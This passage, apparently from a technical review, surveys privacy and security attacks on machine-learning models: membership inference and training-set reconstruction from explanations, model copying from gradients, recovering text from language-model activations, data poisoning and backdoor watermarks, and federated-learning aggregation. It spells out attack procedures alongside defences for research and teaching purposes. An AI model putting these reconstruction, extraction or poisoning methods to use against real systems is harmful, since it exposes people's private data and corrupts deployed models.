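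Jayaraman and Evans also argue that population-level inference can be harmful. They accept the label "science" for it only when the attacker already knows the population well. If an attacker learns something new about the population from a model, the model can expose people whether or not their records were in its training data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union moved some way towards Wachter and Mittelstadt's position in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and a state commission published the declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might infer the person's sexual orientation. The court ruled that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, which EU law protects more strictly, even though the declaration never mentions sexual orientation.

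However, a partner's name makes that inference almost certain, and the judgment did not settle how probable an inference has to be. It is unclear whether a 60% estimate about Ann's health would qualify.

McSherry argues persuasively that the study did not breach Ann's privacy, but it does not follow that the insurer may use the result as it likes. Someone who accepts his definition can still support a law that forbids insurers to act on such estimates. The dispute matters more for companies that draw inferences about named people. If the email provider's filter has learned to let maternity mail through to one user, the provider has inferred something about her health that she never told it. If she asks why an advertisement for prenatal vitamins reached her inbox, an honest explanation would have to include that inference.

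## How much private information do explanations give away?

If the provider explains the prenatal vitamin advertisement to the user who received it, anyone else who can read the explanation may learn something private about that user. Explanations can also expose people who never asked for one. For example, if the provider showed the accountant the training messages that caused the filter to block his invoices, he would see other people's messages.

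### Showing the training examples

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured how much private information is disclosed by explanations that show the few training records with the most influence on a prediction, a method Koh and Liang proposed. An attacker who has a copy of someone's record can submit it and check whether the explanation includes that same record. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the record was in the training data.

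The researchers used 2,000 records of diabetic hospital patients, 2,000 US census records and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They trained logistic regression models. For the photographs, this meant training only the last layer of an existing network. The table gives the share of training records that appeared in their own explanations.

| Records shown per explanation | Hospital | Photographs | Census |
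|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 63% | 24% | 21% |
| 10 | 75% | 28% | 28% |

With larger training sets the share fell slowly, but the number of exposed records rose.

A record tends to appear in its own explanation when few other records give the model the same information, so some small groups were much more exposed. When explanations showed five records, every hospital patient under ten appeared in their own explanation. These children made up 0.2% of the data, or about four in each training set, so this result is based on few cases. Among the photographs, 84% of those with birds appeared in their own explanations, compared with 24% overall. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, also reports higher risks for outliers and for hard-to-predict members of minority groups.

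Being in a small group did not always make people more likely to appear in their own explanations, however. In the census data, people under 20 did so only 1% of the time and Black people 16% of the time, compared with 21% overall. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and almost nobody under 20 did. Age predicted the answer so well that no single young person's record mattered much. In the hospital data, differences between ethnic groups were small.

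An attacker who starts with no records can try to reconstruct the training set. Random queries soon stop working because the same few peculiar records keep coming back. Shokri and colleagues therefore looked for queries on which the records already found have no influence. Let $w$ and $b$ be the parameters of the logistic regression model, and $w_z$ and $b_z$ the parameters after training without record $z$. Record $z$ has no influence on a query $x$ if both models give it the same score, which happens when

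$$(w-w_z)\cdot x+(b-b_z)=0$$

The attacker can work out this equation from a series of nearby queries, then choose new queries that satisfy it to get a different record back. Each equation uses up one dimension, which limits the attack to roughly as many records as there are features. The attack recovered 99.4% of the photographs, which had 2,048 features each, but only 4.6% of the census records, which had 104, and 4.0% of the hospital records, which had 127.

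These were small datasets and simple models, and reconstructing the training set of a large network would be harder. But in a review of 57 studies, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) warn that showing data points as explanations can breach privacy even without a reconstruction attack.

### What the size of a gradient reveals

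An explanation that lists words instead of messages leaks less directly. For a word-weight filter that gives a message the score $p$, the gradient of the score is

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,w$$

If the score is 0.99, the explanation multiplies the weights by about 0.01. If the score is 0.7, it multiplies them by 0.21, so every number in the explanation is about 21 times as large and the variance of those numbers is about 450 times as large. Training pushes the scores of training messages towards 0 or 1, away from the decision boundary where the verdict changes. Shokri and colleagues therefore guessed that a record was in the training data if its explanation had low variance.

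The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. Both models had overfitted. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones. On the census and diabetes data, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on training records, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on photographs, because gradients vary so much from one image to the next.

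In tests on artificial data with fewer than about 100 features, the size of the gradient was almost unrelated to whether a record was in the training data, because new records were as likely as training records to lie near the decision boundary. A relationship appeared at around 1,000 features and weakened when there were too many for the model to learn the training data.

In the word-weight example, anyone who already knows the score $p$ and the weights learns nothing more from the gradient. This is consistent with the experiments, where combining the explanation with the prediction or the loss worked no better than using the most informative of them alone. Publishing gradients may therefore add little membership risk if a provider already publishes exact scores, but could add more if it publishes only "spam" or "not spam".

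Attacks on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues regard this as a possible flaw in the explanation methods, because the models had memorized many training labels and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It identifies five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation, each of which needs a different defence.

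| Route | Example with a spam filter | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the service | A spammer requests the reasons for a verdict on his own message | Less detailed explanations, limits on queries |
| Derive it from predictions | He deletes one word at a time and watches the score | Less detailed scores |
| Get someone else's report | He intercepts the explanation sent to the charity | Encryption, access controls, prompt deletion |
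| Use privileged access | An employee looks up influence scores kept for debugging | Fewer people with access |
| Download a published model | The provider releases a simple set of rules that imitates the filter | Privacy tests before release |

The third route threatens the person whose input the report explains, even if that input was never in the training data. Suppose a linear filter explains its scores with SHAP, and that it treats the words as independent. The contribution of word $i$ is then $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the number of times the word occurs in the message and $\bar x_i$ is its average count. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can solve for the count:

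$$x_i=\bar x_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

In a linear model, if "prenatal" has a weight of 0.5, an average count of 0.1 and a contribution of 1.45, it occurs three times in the message. Reconstruction from more complex models is approximate. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Luo and colleagues on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, in which the attacker learned from his own queries how inputs relate to explanations, then used other customers' explanations to reconstruct their data. Differentially private training would not prevent this, because it protects only the training records.

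To measure what an explanation adds, Oksuz and colleagues compare the same attack with and without it:

$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q)$$

$M$ measures the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's ordinary output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as the charity's newsletter with two fewer images. In one study of brain recordings, membership inference was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them.

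Many studies do not isolate how much explanations add to an attack's success. One strong attack used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter. A version that chose them without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so part of the original attack's success came from the rest of the method.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting. In one test, an attack based on the distance between a loan applicant's record and its counterfactual identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. On several other combinations of data and method, the same attack performed about as well as guessing. Leakage depends on whether the explanation contains the information an attack needs, so a list of "safe" explanation methods would be misleading.

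### Copying the model

Explanations can also expose the model itself. The loss is mainly commercial, but an attacker with a copy can use it to prepare attacks on the training data. The attacker can also test reworded spam on the copy any number of times without the provider noticing.

For a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so one explanation reveals every weight. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network divides the input space into regions where the gradient is constant. Crossing between regions switches a single hidden unit on or off, which changes the gradient by that unit's weights. The attacker follows a line through the input space, finds each point where the gradient changes, and recovers the weights of the unit that switched there, apart from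 their sign. A few more queries determine the signs.

With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units, the network has about $dh$ parameters. Recovering them from ordinary outputs takes on the order of $dh$ queries, because each output is a single number. A gradient contains $d$ numbers, so the attack needs only about $h\log h$ queries when it uses gradients.

In experiments with a deeper network that recognised handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold. Copying a large model can still take millions of queries. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, gradients reduced the number from 20 million to 2.5 million for a copy with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

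Limiting queries is a weak defence because a spammer needs so few and can spread them over several accounts. A provider could give the charity a short reason, such as "looks like a bulk mailing", which contains much less information than a gradient.

### Recovering text from activations

An engineer who inspects the filter's internals may want to keep the activations for later tests or send them to an outside auditor. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) showed that activations can be equivalent to the original text, so they are not necessarily anonymous.

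Researchers have proved that, in a standard type of language model, two different texts almost never produce the same final activation. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two texts' final activations as a function of the model's parameters. The model's operations are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that random parameters have zero probability of falling in. Some parameters do separate the two texts, so the function cannot be zero for all parameters. Training by gradient descent does not move randomly initialised parameters into the set where it is zero either. The researchers also compared 100,000 texts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons for each model, and found no two with the same final activation.

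The algorithm can recover a text one token at a time because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries different first tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 attempts. In practice, it uses gradients to guide the search and needs only about 60 attempts per position.

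The algorithm recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered all 50 texts of 10 tokens from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their parameters rounded to save memory. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a slower method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token texts exactly. Most errors involved common function words, so the method usually recovered the sensitive words correctly.

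Both methods need the model's parameters and the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the final activation to future work. Keeping one summary vector per message may still be unsafe, because other attacks cited by Słowikowski and Majewski reconstruct text from a single vector.

Adding enough noise can help protect inputs. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, reconstructed inputs accurately despite common defences that add random noise or remove some of the activations, although some layers resisted better than others. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, used training to reduce the information that activations carry about the text, which cut attack success by up to 35%. *SpliTEE* (2026) adds differentially private noise, which left reconstructions with only about 5% similarity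 in meaning to the originals. At $\varepsilon=1$, asking GPT-5.4 to repair the reconstructed text brought no meaningful improvement. However, such noise may also hide the property an engineer wants to study.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored activations need the same legal protection as the text they came from. If a provider promises to delete mail after 30 days, it should delete the activations too. If an auditor only needs to know whether a probe works, the provider can run the probe itself and share the overall accuracy.

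### Defences and what they cost

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, add noise while computing an explanation. Like LIME, their method explains the decision on an input $z$ by fitting a simple linear model $\phi$ to the model's outputs on $m$ example records, with more weight on records close to $z$:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha(\lVert x_j-z\rVert)\,\big(\phi\cdot(x_j-z)-f(x_j)\big)^2$$

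The weighting function $\alpha$ limits how much any one record can change the gradient of this loss, and noise added at each training step hides the record's remaining effect. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the resulting error is proportional to $\sqrt n/(m\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number of records. Ten times as many records make the bound ten times smaller, while going from 100 features to 100,000 makes it about 32 times larger. Private explanations are therefore more practical for a loan model with a few dozen features than for a text filter with a large vocabulary.

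The privacy loss also adds up with each explanation. By the simplest calculation, 50 explanations with $\varepsilon=0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 5, which raises the factor in the guarantee from about 1.1 to 148. The total grows more slowly under tighter calculations. Patel and colleagues reduce this loss by starting each new explanation from earlier ones for similar inputs, which they can reuse without further privacy loss.

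If the provider trained the filter itself with differential privacy, explanations computed only from the filter cause no further privacy loss for its training data. But Patel and colleagues found that stronger privacy in the model made explanations worse. The harm may fall mostly on unusual people, since Shokri and colleagues warn that minorities may have to choose between having their records exposed and getting poor explanations.

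Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (*DeepLeak*, 2026) tried simpler changes to 15 explanation methods for image models. They limited extreme values, set small ones to zero and added noise, or adjusted a method's own settings if it had any. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training images that their attack identified from explanations alone while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. Guessing would also identify 0.1% of the training images.

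| Explanation method | Default | DeepLeak | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 5.24% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% | 0.84% | 0.19% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors (features that fix the decision) | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

DeepLeak often matched or beat private training with $\varepsilon=8$, which reduced the model's performance by 10%. But Anchors still leaked a lot, and none of the changes has a formal guarantee. Ben Hmida and colleagues tuned the changes against their own attack, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

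The default figures depend on how the researchers trained the attack. When they trained it on non-members from the same source as the members, it identified at most 0.52% of the model's training images with any of the seven methods tested. The much higher figures came from training it on non-members from a different source. These higher figures show that LIME and SmoothGrad can leak private information in some conditions, but not that they usually do.

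The reported loss in explanation quality, at most 3.3% on average, is weak evidence that the explanations stayed accurate, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that highlighted the same pixels in every image would get a perfect score. On a set of traffic-sign images, adding random noise to saliency maps improved this measure by 88%, although noise cannot make a map more accurate.

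A provider can limit who receives an explanation without making it worse for those who do receive it. The provider's data team can see which training messages influenced the accountant's invoices, while the accountant learns only that users had wrongly reported several hundred similar invoices as spam. The user who received the vitamin advertisement can read the reason after logging in, and the provider can delete the report soon afterwards. These limits would not stop a spammer from working out his own explanation from the filter's scores.

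## Do robustness and privacy help or hinder each other?

An email provider may use adversarial training to stop spammers from getting past its filter by rewording their messages, but this often makes it easier to work out whose mail the filter was trained on. Defences against planted training data tend to make this harder, because they limit how much a few messages can change the filter, and differential privacy requires a similar limit. Strobel and Shokri drew this contrast in their review, and later work mostly supports it, with exceptions to both patterns.

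### Robust models and membership inference

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, attacked models trained with six defences against altered inputs. Their basic attack classifies an example as training data if the model is confident enough about its label. Other versions use the model's confidence after the worst change an attack or certificate can find. Half the examples in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the highest attack accuracy on each dataset, and the last column compares the attack's lead over random guessing for defended and undefended models.

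| Data | Ordinary training | Robust training | Ratio of leads over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 |
| Faces of 38 people | 55.9% | 76.1% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2.0 |
| Phone motion sensors | 55.4% | 60.1% | 1.9 |

A robust model learns to give steady answers near its training examples, but this steadiness carries over poorly to new examples. On CIFAR-10, the robust model classified 96% of attacked training images correctly and only 47% of attacked test images. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly and use whether the model's answer changes as evidence of whether the image was in the training data. Each training example also has more influence on a robust model than on a standard one. When Song and colleagues retrained both models without certain images, the robust model's confidence on those images changed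 more.

Their other experiments fit this explanation. Increasing the allowed change from 2/255 to 8/255 per pixel raised the attack's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.7%. Larger networks, which can fit more of the altered images, leaked more. On Fashion-MNIST, three defences that provide certificates leaked very little, with attack accuracies of at most 53%, but they also fit the training data poorly. When the researchers cut the CIFAR-10 training set to a fifth of its size, so that one of these defences could fit it, the attack was up to 78.5% accurate against the defended model, compared with 71.5% against an ordinarily trained one.

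These figures are close to a worst case, because Song and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best each time. The even split between members and non-members also makes the attack look more reliable. If it classifies 75.7% of each group correctly but only one candidate in ten is a member, only about 26% of the people it flags are members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar drop for a leading membership attack, which also did worse against models trained to avoid overfitting. This result gives reason to doubt the size of the risk, but it doesn't change the comparison between robust and ordinary models.

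### Is the leak unavoidable?

If robust models leak because they overfit, a provider can try to reduce the overfitting. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also links the leakage to overfitting. Song and colleagues tested a method that trains the network to treat an altered example much like the original. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5% and the model's ordinary accuracy by about 4 points. On faces, it lowered the attack's accuracy only from 68.8% to 63.1%. *DeMem* (2024) describes a method that reduces memorization during adversarial training, and reports that it improves privacy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while preserving robustness.

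Robust training can even overfit less than ordinary training. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved this for a simple linear classifier. Each feature averages $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $n$ training examples, and an attacker can change each feature by up to $r$. Hayes measures overfitting by the gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on training examples. From his formulas, the gap is smaller with adversarial training when

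$$e^{-n(r^2+2r\mu)/2\sigma^2}+e^{-n(r^2-2r\mu)/2\sigma^2}<2$$

With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=10$ and $r=0.5$, this holds for up to 104 examples and fails for any larger number. With little data, a filter learns many weights from chance patterns, and adversarial training reduces those weights. With more data, the influence of chance patterns falls faster under ordinary training. Adversarial training also gives the smaller gap at every $n$ if $r=2\mu$, but a change that large can make a typical spam message look like a typical genuine one.

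Hayes saw the same reversal in experiments with CIFAR-10. Robust models resisted membership inference better than standard ones when trained on 200 to 500 images, and worse when trained on many more. His example shows that adversarial training does not always increase membership risk. Most providers have far more than 500 messages, though, so they should expect the leak that Song and colleagues found.

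### Reconstructing a face

Robust models can also expose people through model inversion attacks, which may not depend on overfitting. In such an attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition model uses an image generator to search for a face that the model strongly associates with a chosen person. The attack succeeds if a separate recognition model identifies the result as that person.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested whether memorization makes it possible to reconstruct training images from a network. They trained networks on faces with shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing them. The networks learned more than 99% of the labels, but attempts to reconstruct the faces failed. Reconstruction did produce recognizable faces from networks trained with over 97% of each image's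 pixels deleted.

Torp and colleagues attribute reconstruction to robust features, the visible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had distinguished from fragile ones. An attacker can recover the shape of Ann's face from a model that recognises her by it, but recovers little that a person would recognise if the model relies on faint textures. Across three existing defences, resistance to altered inputs closely predicted the reconstruction rate ($R^2=0.95$). Torp and colleagues then trained a network to favour fragile features, which cut the rate from 84% to 6.5% but made the network easier to fool. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the features deliberately and the reconstruction rate fell.

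Several newer defences seemed to offer privacy without this trade-off. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) attacked them again, changing only the attack's loss function and learning rate. Against a defence called NegLS, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The faces had been recoverable all along, but the earlier attack had searched for them poorly. Smith and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to judge the reconstructions. With both changes, the original formula's fit to the leakage across 13 defences and training methods rose from 0.32 to 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

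The evidence leaves open whether a future defence could prevent reconstruction and stay robust. It also comes only from face recognition, where robust features are visible to people, and a spam filter may behave differently. Differential privacy for single photographs may help as little as it does for single posts.

### How privacy limits poisoning

Against planted messages, a privacy guarantee helps directly. Let $P_0$ be the probability of some bad outcome, such as a filter that blocks a particular company's mail, when nobody has tampered with the data. If the provider trains with pure differential privacy ($\delta=0$), the bound for groups of people applies to planted messages too. Each one multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after $k$ of them

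$$P_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_0$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $P_0=1\%$, ten planted messages can raise the probability to at most 2.7%, and thirty to at most 20%. With fifty, the bound is 148%, which doesn't constrain a probability. Altering an existing message counts as two steps, because it removes one record and adds another.

The bound covers every possible outcome, including backdoors that nobody has thought to test for. With a small allowance $\delta$, the same argument gives

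$$P_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_0+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For ten messages and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the extra term is only about 0.000016.

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved that differential privacy limits attackers who alter training data to pursue a numerical goal, such as minimising the distance between the trained model and one they prefer. To cut the expected distance to a tenth under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, an attacker has to change at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ records, or 24 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two private training methods. The attacks worked when enough records could be changed, but did less damage than the theorem allows.

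The guarantee is weak at the settings that developers often use. At $\varepsilon=8$, the factor for a single planted message is already almost 3,000. To keep the factor at 2.7 for the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, a developer would need $\varepsilon=0.004$, which would require a lot of noise. Private training may still make poisoning harder at a larger $\varepsilon$, but the developer would have to show that by experiment.

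Differential privacy's guarantee also does not cover a reworded message sent to the trained filter. In 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues adapted the mathematics of differential privacy to altered inputs. Their method adds noise inside the network so that a small change to an input can change the output probabilities only slightly. The same mathematics can therefore protect a filter's training records or its verdicts, depending on where the engineer applies it. Song and colleagues found that Lecuyer's method, too, made membership inference easier.

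### From robust estimates to private ones

Under some conditions, robustness to corrupted data leads to privacy. Dwork and Lei observed in 2009 that robust statistics are good starting points for private ones. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) turned this observation into a general method for converting a robust estimator into a private one.

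Suppose the provider wants to publish the typical length of its users' messages. For each possible answer $\theta$, let $s(\theta)$ be the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return something close to $\theta$. The provider then picks an answer at random, with probabilities given by

$$\Pr[\theta]\propto e^{-\varepsilon s(\theta)/2}$$

Changing one record changes every $s(\theta)$ by at most 1. Each answer's weight therefore changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and so does the total of all the weights. So the probability of any answer changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is the privacy guarantee.

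Robustness makes the published answer accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers, each of which would take 200 changed records to reach, and one good answer with a score of 0. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each bad answer has a weight of $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, and the chance of picking any of them is about 4%. If the provider used an ordinary average, one very long message could produce any of the bad answers, so each would have a weight of 0.95 and the published answer would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

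Asi and Duchi had earlier used scores of this kind in a method called the inverse sensitivity mechanism. Hopkins and colleagues showed that such a conversion can give private estimators with nearly the best possible accuracy for many standard problems. Leaving aside constants and smaller factors, estimating the averages of $d$ features to within a total error of $\alpha$ takes about

$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2}+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}+\frac{d\log R}{\varepsilon}$$

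records, where $R$ is a limit on the size of the true answer. For 100 features, an error of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=1$, the first term is 10,000, and the second, which is part of the cost of privacy, adds only 1,000. The resulting estimator also resists a small share of corrupted records, which add an error roughly proportional to that share.

The conversion gives a pure guarantee only if the possible answers lie within a known range, because an unlimited number of bad answers would outweigh the good one. Computing the scores can take impractically long, although Hopkins and colleagues found fast methods for some important cases. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains why robustness alone is not enough for privacy. A robust method needs only to limit the effect of outliers on data of the expected kind, while a private one must limit the effect of every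 record, including ordinary ones, on any dataset. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the conversion to problems where the unknown quantity is itself random.

In the other direction, Georgiev and Hopkins proved that private methods must also be robust if they almost never fail, as the bound on $P_k$ suggests. If a method fails with probability $\beta$ on clean data, its failure probability stays below 1 until an attacker has changed about $\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$ records. To withstand 100 corrupted records with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it needs a $\beta$ below $e^{-10}$. Hopkins and colleagues note that most fast private estimators fail too often for this result to apply.

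All these theorems are about estimating quantities such as averages. They give some reason to expect privacy and resistance to poisoning to go together in neural networks, but they do not prove this.

### Poisoning that exposes other people

An attacker can also plant messages to learn about somebody else's mail. Suppose he has a copy of a letter from a fertility clinic and wants to know whether the provider trained on it. The filter was trained on many similar letters, so he can hardly tell from its spam score whether this one was used. The score is 0.01 if the letter was in the training data and 0.02 if it was not.

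He therefore submits four copies of the letter, all labelled "spam". If the genuine letter is absent from the training data, a filter that memorizes these copies gives the letter a score near 1. If the genuine letter is present with the label "not spam", four of the five copies are labelled "spam", and a filter that matches those proportions gives it a score of 0.8. The gap between the two scores has grown from 0.01 to about 0.2. The planted copies made an ordinary letter an exception, and a model's output for an exception depends heavily on whether that record was in the training data.

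Tramèr and colleagues introduced this kind of attack, called Truth Serum, in 2022. Real networks match proportions less exactly, but the principle is the same.

Differential privacy still holds against this attack, even if the training data are full of planted messages. But a provider may have accepted a large $\varepsilon$ because it expects leakage in practice to be much lower than the worst case. That expectation is less reliable when an attacker can plant messages that move the data closer to the worst case. Any test of the filter's privacy should therefore include an attacker who can poison the data.

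### Hidden updates in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The provider sends the current filter to each user's phone. Each phone uses its stored mail to compute an update, which is a suggested change to the parameters, and the provider averages the updates. If the filter gives each word a weight, an update based on one message changes only the weights of the words in that message, so anyone who sees the update can list those words.

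Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates for one weight are 2 for Ann, 5 for Ben and −1 for Cara. Ann and Ben share the number 7, Ann and Cara share 3, and Ben and Cara share 10. The phones send

$$2+7+3=12,\qquad 5-7+10=8,\qquad -1-3-10=-14$$

These add up to 6, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel out. Real systems use very large random numbers, so that a masked update reveals nothing by itself.

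Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the provider, including malicious ones. Suppose four honest phones send 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, and a spammer's phone sends 50. The average is 10.8, so the spammer has taken control of the weight. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median, which is 1 here. But the provider needs the five separate numbers to find the median, and under secure aggregation it receives only their total, 54. Five honest phones that each sent 10.8 would have produced the same total. No calculation on the total can distinguish these cases, so any system that reveals only the total has this conflict.

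The provider can compromise by revealing slightly more. It might divide 1,000 phones at random into 100 groups of ten, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. Twenty malicious phones can corrupt at most 20 groups, so the median stays within the range of the averages from groups without attackers. However, each user is hidden among only ten people. With ten groups of 100, users would be better hidden, but on average only about one group would contain no attacker.

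Another option is to require each phone to prove cryptographically that its hidden update is below a size limit. With a limit of 2, the spammer in the earlier example could raise the average only to 1.2. The limit is less effective against many attackers who each stay just below it.

Differential privacy makes the choice harder. With secure aggregation, each phone can add a little noise to its update, and the total will contain enough to protect everyone. If the provider sees every update separately, each update needs enough noise on its own to protect its owner. With 1,000 phones, the total then contains about 32 times as much noise (the square root of 1,000).

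The extra noise also makes each attacker more effective. Suppose a tenth of the phones are malicious and send enormous values. This moves the median by about 0.14 standard deviations of the honest updates. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the shift is 0.014, but if each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the shift becomes 0.28. Recruiting more phones would average out the random noise but would not reduce this shift, which depends on the share of attackers. The larger shift adds to the separate drawbacks of privacy and robustness.

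In the doctoral thesis *The Cost of Trust in Machine Learning*, Allouah (2025) analyses these trade-offs in terms of accuracy, assumptions and computation, and concludes that privacy mechanisms can hinder robustness. Allouah also identifies a helpful interaction, in which robust training can be a foundation for efficient unlearning, which reduces accuracy much less than full privacy does.

### Can anyone predict a conflict?

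Testing how every defence affects every risk would take a lot of work. In their survey of these interactions, Duddu and colleagues propose predicting them from two common causes, overfitting and memorization. They list factors that affect both causes, including the size of the training set, the number of parameters, how long the tail of the data distribution is, and how differently the model treats training records and new ones. For each factor, an engineer asks how the defence changes it and how that change affects the risk the defence wasn't designed to address.

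Adversarial training, for example, makes a model behave more differently on training records than on new ones. Membership inference relies on that difference, so the method predicts that the risk will rise. It also predicts a higher risk for larger networks and smaller training sets, which matches what Song and colleagues found for network size and what Hayes found for training-set size. But it would not have predicted that robust models would leak less than ordinary ones on 200 to 500 images. The networks trained on the shuffled faces are harder to explain, because they memorized nearly everything and still resisted reconstruction. The method therefore seems to work better for attacks on single records than for attacks that recover general patterns.

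Duddu and colleagues used the method to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both. These results are encouraging, but two successes are too few to show how often the method works.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) ran a larger test of a related method in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. They asked when two defences can protect the same model without weakening each other. A simple rule is to combine defences only if they apply at different stages (before, during or after training). The rule fails for some watermarks. A developer may plant a harmless backdoor in the training data so that it can later recognise stolen copies of its model. Adversarial training happens at a later stage, so the rule allows the combination, but adversarial training suppresses the backdoor and destroys the watermark.

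Their method, Def\Con, checks for two kinds of interference. The later defence may remove something the earlier one relies on, as with the watermark, or it may override the earlier one's changes. According to Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), an overview of the group's work, Def\Con correctly predicted whether defences would work together in 27 of 30 previously untested combinations and 7 of 8 from earlier studies. On the 30 new combinations, its balanced accuracy was 86%, compared with 36% for the simple rule. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to combinations that work and those that don't, so random guessing would average 50%, better than the simple rule.

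Thirty combinations is still a small sample, and the experiments covered only classifiers. Even a correct prediction applies only to the defences as they exist now. Adversarial training and differentially private training both act during training, and some studies found that combining them makes a model do worse on new data. *DeMem* also warns that private training can significantly weaken robustness. But other researchers have redesigned the training procedure to include both while keeping the privacy guarantee. This conflict therefore comes at least partly from current methods, unlike the one between secure aggregation and inspecting each update.

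Nobody has proved that a model must give up privacy to resist altered inputs. Any such theorem would have to require some accuracy, because a useless model can be both private and robust. For example, a spam filter that lets every message through resists all rewording and reveals nothing about its training emails.

### Attackers who share results

Threat models usually describe one attacker at a time, but two attackers with different goals can help each other. Duddu and colleagues (2026) divide such collusion into cases where one attacker poisons the training data to help another attack the finished model, and cases where both attack the finished model.

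Truth Serum shows how the first can work, since one person could plant the copies of the clinic letter and another could query the filter. Duddu and colleagues predict similar cases by reusing several factors from their account of defences. If poisoning lengthens the tail of the data distribution, or makes training records easier to distinguish from others, it should help any attack that depends on those differences.

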